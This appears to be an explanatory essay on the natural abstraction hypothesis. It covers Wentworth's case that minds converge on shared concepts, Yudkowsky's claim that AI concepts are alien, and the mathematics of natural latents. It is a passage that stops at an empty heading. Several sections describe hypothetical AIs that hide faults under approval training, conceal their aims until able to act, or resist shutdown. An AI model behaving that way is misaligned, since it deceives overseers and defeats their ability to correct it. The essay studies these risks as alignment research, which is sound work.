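# The natural abstraction hypothesis and the risk of alien AI concepts

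## What the natural abstraction hypothesis says and why it matters for alignment

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that very different minds studying the same world will end up with roughly the same concepts, because the structure of the world makes some summaries far more useful than others. For example, a human, an alien and an AI would all develop something like the concepts "tree" and "temperature". John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), holds this view.

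The conjecture matters for alignment because nobody writes concepts into a modern AI by hand. *The Story So Far*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes large language models as "grown, not built". Researchers run data through a neural network until it works, and the network picks up whatever notions it has of people, harm or honesty during this training. An engineer who wants such a system to look after a forest has no variable named "forest" to refer to, only billions of numbers. If some pattern among them matches her own concept, she might find it and aim the system at it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, expects an AI's concepts to be utterly alien, in which case there would be no matching pattern to aim at.

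### What pointing at a concept involves

An abstraction, as used here, is a short summary of a system that keeps only the information relevant to other parts of the world. A mind's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to divide up and model the world. Most of those concepts stand for latent variables, which are quantities in a model that help explain observations but are not observed directly. For example, when a person sees a tree, their eyes receive light and their brain infers the tree from it.

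*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that human values are mostly about latent variables, which makes them hard to specify. People care about trees, cars and other people, including people they will never meet. They care how those things really are, so a goal defined over sense data won't work. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible futures and asks for a ranking. The person ranks futures with mass graves on the news lower, and the AI learns to prefer futures where massacres go unreported. A goal defined over atoms fails too, since people had values long before they had heard of atoms. Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world, as when a person sincerely wants ghosts to be happy. The "pointers problem" is to say which structures in the world, or in another mind's model of it, a latent variable corresponds to, and what "corresponds" means.

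Many researchers would settle, at least at first, for the more modest goal of corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and let people change it or shut it down. But nobody can define corrigibility in terms of atoms or network weights either.

### The gas in the box

Wentworth's standard example of a concept that comes from the world itself uses a gas, modeled as many tiny balls bouncing around in a closed box without losing energy. An observer measures every ball's position and velocity as precisely as the instruments allow, then tries to predict where the balls will be later.

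The prediction quickly becomes inaccurate, because a small error in where one ball strikes another becomes a larger error in the direction it leaves. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth said that the error roughly doubles with each collision between billiard balls. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found that it grows by a factor of about five per bounce in pinball, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the table's disks after twelve bounces. Five to the twelfth power is about 240 million, which takes an atom's width to a couple of centimetres. At that rate, measuring ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only one or two bounces.

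*Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, another of Wentworth's essays, makes the same point in terms of digits. Each ball's starting position is a number with infinitely many decimal places, and the observer knows only the first few. As the balls collide, their large-scale motion comes to depend on later and later digits, and soon on digits that nobody has measured.

Errors in a few quantities do not grow. Collisions transfer energy between balls without changing the total, so an error in the total energy stays the same size. The number of balls and the volume of the box also stay constant. After a short time, nothing else the observer knew is useful, and the best possible prediction is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard statistical spread of molecular velocities, for that energy, number of balls and volume.

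None of this depends on the observer, although one that knew the starting state exactly and had the computing power to follow it could do better. According to a passage quoted in *The Plan* (2023), one of Wentworth's yearly accounts of his strategy, even a superintelligence with superb but finite instruments would fall back on the same distribution as a human physicist. It would still track energy even if its mind were built nothing like ours.

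Gases are an unusually clean case, and other systems may not behave this way. Wentworth thinks they do, because most mathematical functions are extremely sensitive to their inputs. Suppose a function with a million binary inputs and one binary output is picked at random, and an observer knows the function and all but 50 of the inputs. The unknown bits leave 2^50 possible cases, and the output is 1 in very nearly half of them, so the observer has less than a quadrillionth of a bit of information about the output. Real observers are always missing some inputs, so anything they can predict must be one of the rare quantities that don't depend on every detail. This argument is suggestive at best, because the functions found in nature are not a random sample, and Wentworth concedes that we still lack a proper characterisation of the insensitive ones.

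### Three claims in one

Wentworth gave the hypothesis its standard form in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), where he split it into three claims.

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself holds all the information that is relevant far away.
- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
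- **Convergence.** Minds built in many different ways arrive at these summaries, or at something very close to them, and think with them.

Abstractability can be written as P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X)), where X is the full state of a system, Y is the state of something far away, and f(X) is a summary vastly smaller than X. "Far away" can mean distant in space or later in time, as long as enough noisy steps lie in between to drown out the details. A gear contains an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. A sled's speed could in principle depend on many things, even the phase of the moon, but Wentworth reckons that controlling a dozen or so variables is enough in practice.

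The gas example is strong evidence for abstractability in gases and for convergence among minds that study gases, but it has little bearing on whether ordinary words name summaries of this kind. To argue that they do, Wentworth points out that babies learn "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort images of a million bits into apples and non-apples, so a learner with no prior idea of what a concept looks like would need something like 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures. Babies must therefore start from a short list of candidates. But that list could come from the human brain as easily as from the world, and we could expect an AI to share it only if it comes from the world.

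Some human concepts may also fail to match natural abstractions. When the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised the old belief that whales are fish, Wentworth replied that concepts are clusters with blurred edges, and that whales are in the mammal cluster but also at the edge of the fish cluster. He suggested that a sign of an unnatural concept would be that people get confused whenever they use the word for it with each other.

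The whale example also shows that a useful abstraction need not be unique, since sorting animals by body shape and sorting them by descent are both useful. The sled example shows that a small set of variables is enough for prediction, but not that only one such set exists. Alignment needs something close to uniqueness. If there were many equally good ways to divide human affairs into concepts, an AI could predict people very well using one that no human has ever used. Wentworth claims that the natural candidates are discrete, so any minds that have a concept of snow have the same one, with no near-duplicate to mistake for it. He does not claim that all minds have all the same concepts, since islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow. Discreteness is a much stronger claim than abstractability, and the plans below rely on it.

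### From good prediction to good aims

A year earlier, in *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth had set out what the hypothesis would imply for AI. A computer model that simulated every molecule of a group of people would contain their values, in the sense that it would predict everything they would ever choose, but nobody could find those values in it or give them to another program as a goal. Any sufficiently good predictor of the world must likewise contain human values somewhere, because humans are part of what it predicts, and the hard part is pointing to them.

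A molecular simulation of a forest has no variable for "tree", but trained neural networks often have a single neuron, or a direction in the space of their internal activity, that responds to trees. Researchers see this across different architectures and datasets. Wentworth's explanation is that a real network lacks the capacity to pass molecular detail around, so it has to work with summaries, and the summary useful for the most predictions is the natural abstraction. Natural concepts should therefore have simple internal representations that researchers can identify.

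Wentworth argues that human values could be a natural abstraction even though they look like a collection of evolutionary accidents, because trees look like that too and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He takes "human" to be one as well, and expects humans to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. His argument depends heavily on this analogy, and his confidence was limited. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. Given that, he put the chance that ordinary training would then latch onto it at 10–20%. Multiplying the two gives about 10%, his overall figure for alignment by default in the short term, and he guessed half that for the long term.

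Wentworth later said the 70% covered both the hypothesis and a narrower claim, that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He raised that figure to at least 85%, but was less certain that "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values differ widely between distant cultures. This is a retreat from the 2020 wording. Under the narrower claim, an AI could share our concepts of liberty and safety but have no concept that matches how people trade one off against the other.

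### Why not leave the pointing to training?

The figure for the training step is low because any data on what people want is only a proxy for it. In the hopeful scenario, the network already has a concept of human values when the feedback begins, and the feedback is so noisy that using this concept is the easiest way to score well. The data must be good enough to single out human values but too poor to reveal how the researchers collected it, and Wentworth wrote that this window "may not even exist."

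By 2023 he was blunter, saying that he still expected the concepts to be there but expected reward to select the wrong one. Following Yudkowsky, he argued that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so the concept that best predicts their ratings includes those mistakes. An AI that pursues "what raters will score highly" behaves well until that diverges from what the raters meant.

He also doesn't trust developers to catch this by trial and error. They fix the problems they notice, and if they missed a flaw in ten rounds of testing, they will probably miss it in the eleventh. He thinks training on human approval makes this worse because it rewards a system for hiding its faults.

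### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's alternative is to set the AI's goal directly, using a method called "retargeting the search", which *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) describes. Researchers would use interpretability tools, which reveal a network's internal workings, to find the AI's planning process and its concept of a suitable target. They would then rewire the planning process to take that concept as its goal. The method needs two assumptions. Some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis must hold, so that the AI has an internal concept for a suitable target. The AI must also have developed a general-purpose planning process, which works for many goals as a route planner works for many destinations.

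If this worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system acquires a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Someone would still have to choose the target. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" is easier to express in an AI's concepts than "human values", and that engineers may have to combine several of those concepts to form the target and repeat the operation during training. He does not think the bare method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He would want a method that fails gracefully, which is part of the appeal of corrigibility.

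*The Plan* (2025) keeps this as the median path: understand abstraction and agency well enough for interpretability to generalise, look through the AI's concepts for a good target, and retarget the search. Understanding comes first because researchers do not yet know what to look for. They have tried treating single neurons or directions in activation space as the units of meaning, but these have repeatedly turned out to respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this is because researchers choose an ontology for the network instead of discovering the one it has. He studies which features of physical systems make certain abstractions natural, and how trained networks come to represent them. At the end of 2025, the plan was still on its first step. Wentworth had one rigorous starting point for the physical question, the mathematics of natural latents, and described the question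 about networks as wide open.

Both assumptions could fail. Wentworth replies that an AI without a retargetable planner may not be very dangerous, and that many rival schemes would also fail if the hypothesis were false. The second point is a fair comparison, but it isn't otherwise reassuring. Some rival schemes also need less precision. An overseer can act on a rough sign that a model is thinking about pathogens, but a rough sign isn't enough to retarget a planner. A concept can also exist and still be too imprecise to serve as a goal, as *the pointer resolution problem* (2024) argues while granting a weak form of the hypothesis.

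The usual examples make it hard to judge how blurred the relevant concepts are. In *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a researcher sympathetic to the programme complains that Wentworth and his collaborator keep returning to ideal gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness.

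## The case for alien AI concepts, and Wentworth's answer

Yudkowsky argued the opposing view in item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at nearly everything, would kill everyone. He wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He wrote that nobody knew what it was thinking, and that even someone who could read its billions of numbers would probably find very little that translates into human thought.

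### Why an AI's concepts might be alien

Yudkowsky gives no argument in item 33, but he offers one in item 32. He says that words are only the surface of human thought. A network trained on text has access to what people wrote but not to the mental machinery that produced it, so it has to develop its own. It may learn to use the word "grief" correctly in a way unrelated to how a grieving person thinks.

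Commenters on Wentworth's work have suggested other reasons why an AI's concepts might differ from ours. One is that its architecture is different. A person facing a dull task thinks about willpower, whereas an AI might think about power consumption or processor threads. An AI also has different senses and means of acting, and which distinctions are useful depends partly on what a mind wants and can do. For example, the category "weed" matters to gardeners but not to botanists. The training pressures differ too. Kindness and reciprocity evolved in animals that had to live with one another, and nothing similar happened to neural networks. If a chatbot plays Abraham Lincoln, we can't infer that the system underneath is kind because Lincoln was. Someone replied that an actor can play a murderer convincingly with only a rough model of the urge to kill, so the chatbot must have at least a rough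 model of kindness.

These are all differences of degree, since no two human brains are the same, and nobody in the discussion could say how much difference is too much. They also give more reason to expect alien concepts of the mind's own workings than of the outside world. The gas in the box, for example, has the same energy whatever senses the observer has. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in item 21 of his list: questions about what the environment is really like have something like a single answer, because reality "hits back" at wrong predictions. He uses this to argue that an AI's abilities will generalise further than its alignment, since reality does not correct a wrong goal in the same way. But it also supports Wentworth's view of concepts that are learned because they help with prediction. Language models also learn from human writing, so the easiest concepts for them to learn may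 often be ours.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, mainly argues that current techniques will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. This argument doesn't require Lethality 33, because an AI could understand honesty and not care about it. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to the book, accepts that distinction but argues that current AIs learn what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean very early, which makes their motives more likely to form around these concepts. Natural selection couldn't shape motives around "inclusive genetic fitness" in this way, because the animals it acted on had no concept of it. The reply seems right that early concepts make such motives more likely, though it doesn't establish how much more likely.

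### What would follow if the hypothesis failed

Wentworth thinks Lethality 33 accounts for most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, an essay from June 2024, he looked for a "delta", a small difference in belief that produces many larger ones, as one changed parameter can alter everything a program outputs. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. When Wentworth imagined rejecting it himself, he arrived at roughly Yudkowsky's forecasts, and he called a 99% chance of doom "entirely reasonable" in such a world. His argument, which he describes as oversimplified, goes like this:

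1. Someone builds AI agents that pursue goals with far more than human ability. People have nothing to bargain with, so they are safe only if the agents' goals suit them.
2. Human concepts have no faithful and robust translation into the agents' ontology. For instance, the translation might be too long to fit in the system.
3. The agents therefore cannot hold any goal that is made of human concepts.
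4. As the agents become more capable, their concepts become more alien.
5. Sooner or later an agent changes the world enough for the mistranslation to matter, and people die.

The third step rules out almost every technical plan. Nobody can give the agent human values or make it follow instructions as intended, because it has no faithful representation of what the words mean. Corrigibility also fails, unless it is so natural a concept that even a very alien mind would have it. An agent that cares about "humans" protects whatever fits its own version of the concept, and will replace us with something that still meets its definition but is easier to maintain. However good interpretability tools get, they find only rough correlations that break in new situations. The agent would also understand all this, so it would have a reason to hide its aims until it could act on them.

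Most of the argument depends on step 2, where Wentworth says he exaggerated. In such a world, he would actually expect a translation to exist but to be long, so developers would need very high precision to instil it. This much weaker premise makes alignment harder by some unknown amount, and I doubt anyone could get from it to 99% without further argument. Human concepts also aren't very precise. Nobody can say exactly where on a rosebush the rose ends, for example, so an AI does not have to match our concepts exactly.

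Another commenter doubted the last step, arguing that an uploaded person (a human mind running on a computer) would be extremely different from a biological one but might still be human in every way we care about. A future full of an AI's odd version of "humans" might then have some value. That is possible, but too uncertain to plan on.

Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky was basically right about concepts at about 10–20%. With a 99% chance of catastrophe if he was, the overall risk is about 10–20% before counting other ways to fail.

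### Understanding our concepts without using them

Language models already discuss human affairs fluently, and several readers asked how a system could do that without having our concepts. Wentworth answered with a thought experiment. Suppose an AI models the whole world directly as quantum fields, the basic entities of particle physics. Its simulation includes people and so, in a sense, their concepts, but the AI never uses those concepts in its own thinking. When it takes an exam, it simulates the person marking the paper and writes whatever answers that person will mark correct, without interpreting the questions.

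Suppose someone asks this AI to improve a company in ways they would accept after long deliberation. The AI has to represent that goal in terms of fields. In any unfamiliar situation, what it counts as "the company" or "accept" could differ from what the person meant.

A commenter described how training could cause this. Suppose researchers train the AI to predict a philosopher's judgements. It could succeed by modelling the philosopher's beliefs, by predicting sound waves in one part of the room, or by predicting the contents of one computer's memory. All three methods give the same answers until the philosopher leaves the room. After that, their answers differ, and nobody is there to correct the wrong ones. Setting aside some of the data for testing would not catch the problem, because the test data comes from the same room.

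This example is weak as a forecast because no real computer could simulate people at that level, and Wentworth said he was playing devil's advocate. A mind with limited computing power has to use summaries, which is the starting premise of the natural abstraction hypothesis. But the example does show that good predictions about people don't prove that a system thinks in human concepts.

David Jilk objected that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours could not read our textbooks, so it would have to redo science from scratch. Experiments take time, and we could unplug it long before it finished. He added that an AI that understood enough of our concepts to learn our science could probably learn our values too. His first point is a good argument against total alienness, at least for an AI that isn't simulating our libraries atom by atom. His second is less convincing, because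 an AI could share our physics without sharing our ethics, and Yudkowsky's own position turned out to be close to that.

### Yudkowsky's narrower claim

Some readers thought Wentworth had misidentified the disagreement. One, who used to work at MIRI, remembered thinking that translating concepts was hard and critical. This reader recalled that Yudkowsky was more optimistic and thought the problem would probably get solved along the way, since an idea like "carbon atoms in diamond" is stable. Another reader said that MIRI's pessimism was mainly about how an AI plans and forms goals, and would still apply even if the AI's model of the world were full of human concepts.

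Yudkowsky replied the day after the essay, and his reply, listed in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, was far more moderate than Lethality 33. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap between human and AI concepts about actions and what things can be used for, and the least overlap in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them.

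His example is the concept "easy to understand". Whether something is easy depends on who is trying to understand it, so ease isn't a property of the environment. An AI with nothing like effort may lack the concept, and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky added that this concept may be general enough for an AI to have a matching one. But he considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective, and says most people miss this because they mistake the boundaries of these concepts for features of the world.

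When Eli Tyre asked for more examples, someone offered "appealing" as a reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. The marriage example was soon disputed, since a Catholic priest may hold that a couple were never married when their neighbours think they were. I don't think this makes marriage reflective in Yudkowsky's sense, because an outsider could learn both definitions without sharing anyone's psychology. Values are a better example of reflective concepts, because people care about being happy or in pain and about having some control over their own futures, all of which refer back to the mind doing the caring. If a robot's only goal were to reduce the amount of blue in the world, that goal would hardly refer to the robot itself.

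Ebenezer Dukakis questioned whether this matters. He thought he could learn to predict what an alien species finds easy, or considers ethical, without using any of the machinery he uses to reflect on himself. "Easy to understand" would then become "easy for humans to understand", which is an ordinary fact about one species. This seems a strong reply. It shows that an outsider can learn a concept even if it is reflective for us, but not that the outsider would extend it as we would to cases no human has faced.

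Martin Randall pointed out that the 2022 and 2024 statements are far apart. An AI can't easily be alien on a staggering scale and also have "noticeable alignments" with the human ontology. He was careful not to call this a change of mind, since Yudkowsky has said he isn't particularly happy with the 2022 list, and the later remark was part of a conversation. Randall also found the newer version less lethal, noting that a deaf person's concepts for action differ somewhat from a hearing person's, but their thoughts about electrons don't. The newer version is easier to defend, but it still puts the gap where it would do the most harm to alignment, and it is the version Wentworth has to answer.

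Yudkowsky suspected that their larger disagreement was over whether machine learning can robustly point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even when a reasonably short translation exists. In item 19 of his list he makes the same complaint, that training works on sense data and rewards, and nobody knows how to use it to make a system care about particular things in the world behind them. But Wentworth mostly agrees with him on this question. He replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to give builders that control either. He puts his hopes in methods such as retargeting the search, and he expected one more advance on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, before AI takes off.

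### Wentworth's second answer

About eighteen months later, Wentworth returned to the question of reflective concepts. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" the way humans do, but thought the concept might still be natural for any mind that wants to predict humans, even one nothing like ours. The AI would hold it as a fact about us without applying it to its own thinking. That is a reason not to assume the AI will care about the concept, but researchers could still find it and use it. Wentworth said he wasn't confident about this, and guessed that Yudkowsky would mostly agree.

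He also argued that the first jobs he would want a powerful AI to do need few reflective concepts. These jobs look like hard science and engineering, and he doesn't picture giving the instructions in natural language. One of his examples is running uploaded humans, but that requires deciding which features of a person the copy must preserve, which depends on what people value about being themselves. Designing a new battery would have been a better example. The engineering itself is also risky, because a system capable of such work needs some reason not to harm people along the way.

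Wentworth's third point was that corrigibility may not be a reflective concept. Yudkowsky identifies it reflectively, by asking how an error-prone AI that is building another AI would want the second one to behave. But the second AI's actual behavior might have a simple description that doesn't refer to anyone's inner life. Wentworth's candidate is based on instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only as steps toward something else. A cook who needs flour for a cake won't wreck the oven to get it, because the cook only wants the flour for the cake. An AI that treated all its goals this way would avoid interfering with the rest of its users' plans, which sounds a lot like corrigibility.

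I find this the most promising of the three, but it is still a sketch. Yudkowsky has suggested that corrigibility might have a compact core that aliens would also discover. He is pessimistic for a different reason. A capable agent can't achieve much once someone has switched it off, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown. According to him, researchers at MIRI looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts being switched off without trying to bring it about, and they never found one. He compares training such a disposition to teaching a system that is good at arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may learn the exception for familiar sums and drop it on new ones. Corrigibility could therefore be a simple, natural concept and still be hard to maintain as a disposition.

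### Would an AI's concepts include human values?

One commenter argued that humans are enough like goal-seekers that treating them as goal-seekers is an efficient way to predict what they will do. An AI that deals with people should therefore contain their values as fairly explicit variables. The commenter also expected, with less confidence, that the AI would model what people would come to value after more thought, as we do when we watch a younger cousin grow up. It might even model ideals that people fail to live up to, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps predict the mistakes students will make.

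This is a good argument that an AI's model will contain something about human values. It is less clear that there is a single set of values to find. A person who says they want to live but drives to work could be bad at statistics, or could want convenience more than they admit. Behaviour alone can't settle which explanation is correct. Evidence about how brains work and how people evolved would narrow the options, but an AI could predict the driving without choosing between them. The commenter also saw little reason to expect the AI's own goals to have much to do with its model of ours.

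A critic of Wentworth's 2025 plan accepted natural abstractions in general but made an exception for concepts that depend on a particular mental architecture, such as "love" and "humor". An AI could learn which jokes people laugh at, so the critic's better point is about how values develop. What humans will value as they become wiser depends on how human minds reflect, and an AI built differently may extend the same starting values in another direction. This is a problem for plans to install human values and then leave the AI alone, but it matters less for corrigibility, where people keep correcting the AI. The critic also offered no test for which concepts depend on architecture, so it is hard to say how large the exception is.

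Powerful AIs might also converge on concepts that differ from ours. A third commenter expected this because a much lower prediction error may require a different ontology. Adults can follow a four-year-old's explanation of politics in terms of Good people and Evil people and still reject it. Similarly, an AI could understand our concepts perfectly and still consider them a bad model of the world. The commenter thought we would get an AI that can predict how people would rate an outcome, but not one that aims at outcomes people rate highly.

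If that is right, convergence is true but doesn't help us. The history of science offers mixed evidence. Physicists kept "temperature" after learning what heat really is, but chemists dropped "phlogiston", the substance they had once believed was released in burning. Values could likewise be kept or dropped. The commenter acknowledged that the argument was unfinished, writing "Inference step missing here" in two places. One gap comes before the claim that a strong optimiser would form its goals in an ontology with low prediction error. The other is between the claim that this ontology would be alien to ours and the conclusion that the future would be worthless to us.

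### The cruxes

This dispute is partly mathematical. Wentworth needs conditions under which one mind's concepts must translate into another's, even when the two have different architectures and goals. If such a guarantee covered realistic minds, an AI's strange senses or odd training history would no longer be much reason to expect alien concepts. Without one, convergence is only a tendency, and it might stop just as AIs become capable enough for it to matter.

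Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks converge on human concepts. Wentworth expects to find human concepts inside them. Those who think AIs converge on different concepts should expect the match with ours to get worse as models improve, at least beyond some point. How the match changes with capability is therefore more informative than how close it is in any one model.

The hardest question is whether humans and AIs share the concepts that alignment needs. Yudkowsky already grants that an AI would share our concept of electrons, so finding electrons or trees in a network does little to settle his disagreement with Wentworth. Finding a concept that closely matches "what the user intends" or corrigibility would do much more to settle it, particularly if the match held in situations far from the training data.

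## When shared concepts can be guaranteed

Two models can make exactly the same predictions but have quite different contents, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous in the 1970s. Suppose Alice flips a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bob pictures the flips as draws from an urn that starts with one red ball (heads) and one blue ball (tails). After each draw, he puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour. Alice's model contains a fixed bias and Bob's contains a growing collection of balls, but both give every sequence of heads and tails the same probability, so no number of flips can show which is right.

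Two minds can therefore make the same predictions without sharing concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out what else is needed. They assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X and Y, but may disagree about everything else. Alice explains the connection between X and Y with a latent variable A, and Bob explains it with a latent variable B. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that A is a function of B, whatever B Bob has chosen.

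### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two newspapers, X and Y, print the same football score and otherwise have nothing in common. The score has two useful properties.

- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows the latent variable L, X and Y are independent: P(X, Y | L) = P(X | L) · P(Y | L). A reader who already knows the score learns nothing about one paper from the other.
- **Redundancy.** The value of L follows from X alone, and also from Y alone. Either paper is enough to find out the score.

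Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it has both mediation and redundancy. Suppose several newspapers print the score of a match. A minute-by-minute record of the match has only mediation, because nobody could reconstruct it from a printed score. Whether the home side won can be worked out from any of the papers, so it has redundancy, but it lacks mediation because the papers also share the exact score, which the result alone doesn't determine.

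Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so the theory measures the error using entropy, H(L) = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of the possible values of L. Entropy is uncertainty measured in bits, so a fair coin flip has one bit and a certain outcome has none. H(L | X) is the average uncertainty about L that remains after learning X. The redundancy errors are H(L | X) and H(L | Y), which are both zero when redundancy is exact. The mediation error is the number of bits that X reveals about Y to someone who already knows L.

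The central result is that any mediator determines anything redundant. Take a mediator B and a redundant quantity R, and fix the value of B. X and Y are now independent, so nothing calculated from X can carry information about anything calculated from Y. But R calculated from X always equals R calculated from Y. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so fixing B also fixes R. When the conditions hold only roughly, the errors add up:

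H(R | B) ≤ (mediation error) + H(R | X) + H(R | Y)

In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. As in Alice's model, every bias is equally likely at the start. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches will agree unless the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips give the bias to within about 0.03, and a coin has about a 6% chance of being that close to one half. In those cases the other batch's median is about one bit uncertain, so the average uncertainty should be around 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058 bits, about the uncertainty of a bet with a 99.3% chance of winning.

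Wentworth and Lorell double this for the two redundancy conditions and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. They leave a tighter bound of 0.058 bits as an exercise. The tighter bound holds because Carol takes the median from one of the batches, so that batch determines it exactly. Bob's urn has to determine the median too. Given the balls in it after the first batch, the two batches are independent, and counting the balls shows whether heads or tails came up more. So these two very different models share a summary.

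### The translation theorem

Suppose A and B are both mediators. Alice can be sure that A is a function of B, whichever mediator Bob chooses as B, if and only if A is natural.

The "if" half is the result above. If A is redundant and B is a mediator, then B determines A. For the "only if" half, Bob may use X itself as his latent variable, explaining the link between the newspapers by memorising one of them. This counts as mediation, because someone who knows all of X has nothing left to learn about X from Y. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so A must follow from X alone. Bob could equally have memorised Y, so A must also follow from Y alone, which makes A redundant.

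If Bob's latent is also natural, each can be calculated from the other, so they differ only in labelling. If it isn't, Bob's contains everything in Alice's and something more. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator and, by the same reasoning, the largest redundant quantity. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds to favour such variables because a mind with limited capacity to pass on information benefits from the smallest mediator, and one with unreliable inputs benefits from whatever is redundant. This is plausible, but they have no theorem about what minds learn.

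Under these assumptions, a translation must exist for natural concepts. This answers the strongest reading of Lethality 33, on which an AI's concepts might have no translation into ours. But "a function of" is a weak relation, as the example of Bob memorising a newspaper shows. Wentworth's imaginary AI that models the world as quantum fields could also meet the conditions. Some function of its fields would give the score, but that function might be far too complicated for anyone to find.

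### Where the guarantee runs out

Many pairs of observables X and Y have no natural latent. An exact one requires some fact about X that always equals some fact about Y, with nothing else connecting X and Y. The heights of two sisters are correlated, but neither height determines any fact about the other. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) points out that an empty latent, or a copy of X or of Y, is always available as a fallback. The empty latent works well if X and Y are nearly independent, and a copy works well if they are nearly identical. Neither would work well for the sisters' heights.

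Dividing the world into larger pieces can help. One roll of a die reveals almost nothing about how it is loaded, but 500 rolls reveal a lot, so the loading is close to natural between two large batches. It is less clear that this works for the concepts people care about most. As one reader of *Natural Latents* noted, people often care about things that ordinary sensors can't determine. A colleague's face and her emails may each hint that she is unhappy without either being conclusive.

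There is a better case for expecting redundancy in physical systems. Wentworth's earlier Telephone Theorem concerns information passed along a chain, like a message whispered down a line of people. The amount of information each stage carries about the start can't increase, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Whatever gets through after that is approximately conserved, like the energy of a gas. According to *The Plan*, such information must also be present at many times and places, which makes it redundant. If it is also a mediator, it includes all the information that travels far.

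In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who turned Wentworth's sketch of this theorem into a full proof, criticised how heavily he relied on it. The theorem describes what survives in the limit of infinite distance, whereas most useful concepts work at moderate distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed. The later theorems on natural latents answer much of this objection, since they apply to two ordinary observables and have explicit error bounds.

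Their other objection, about who decides what counts as X and Y, still applies. If two particles on a line are either both to the left of a marker or both to the right, and X and Y are their positions, then the side they are on is redundant information. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and the critics argued that this description contains no redundant information. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, so the world comes with a preferred division into patches of space and time. One critic answered that the centre of mass is a perfectly reasonable variable. Wentworth's reply is convincing for eyes and cameras, which do receive the world in patches, but less so for a mind that has moved on to more abstract descriptions, as physicists have.

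Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions, and a small difference between their predictions can have a very large effect. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell describe a channel that carries a million-bit message. Suppose Alice is almost certain that it works perfectly and Bob is almost certain that it outputs random noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2^50, so about 50 bits of evidence, as much as correctly calling 50 coin flips in a row, would bring either of them to the other's view. Alice's latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the input and output have nothing in common. Each latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit under its owner's beliefs, but the two differ by a million bits.

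Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix, which is to build each agent's latent by resampling, drawing a fresh value for each variable given the others. In this example, the agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any particular value of the latent implies about the message. They then proved a bound for the general case, which they call "mediocre" and which gets worse as the number of variables grows.

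Some readers doubted that the example was a problem. One pointed out that a single decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Another thought that a realistic agent would keep two models of the channel, each with its own concepts, and assign a probability to each. Alice and Bob would then share both models and differ only in the probabilities. This seems the most natural solution, but the theorems don't cover it yet. In 2025 Wentworth still listed approximate agreement as a weak point. One version of his theory, based on the lengths of computer programs, avoids this problem, though a reader objected that it has both agents looking at the same data. Approximate agreement matters for alignment because an AI that predicts better than we do will never agree with us exactly.

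### Concepts that keep some noise

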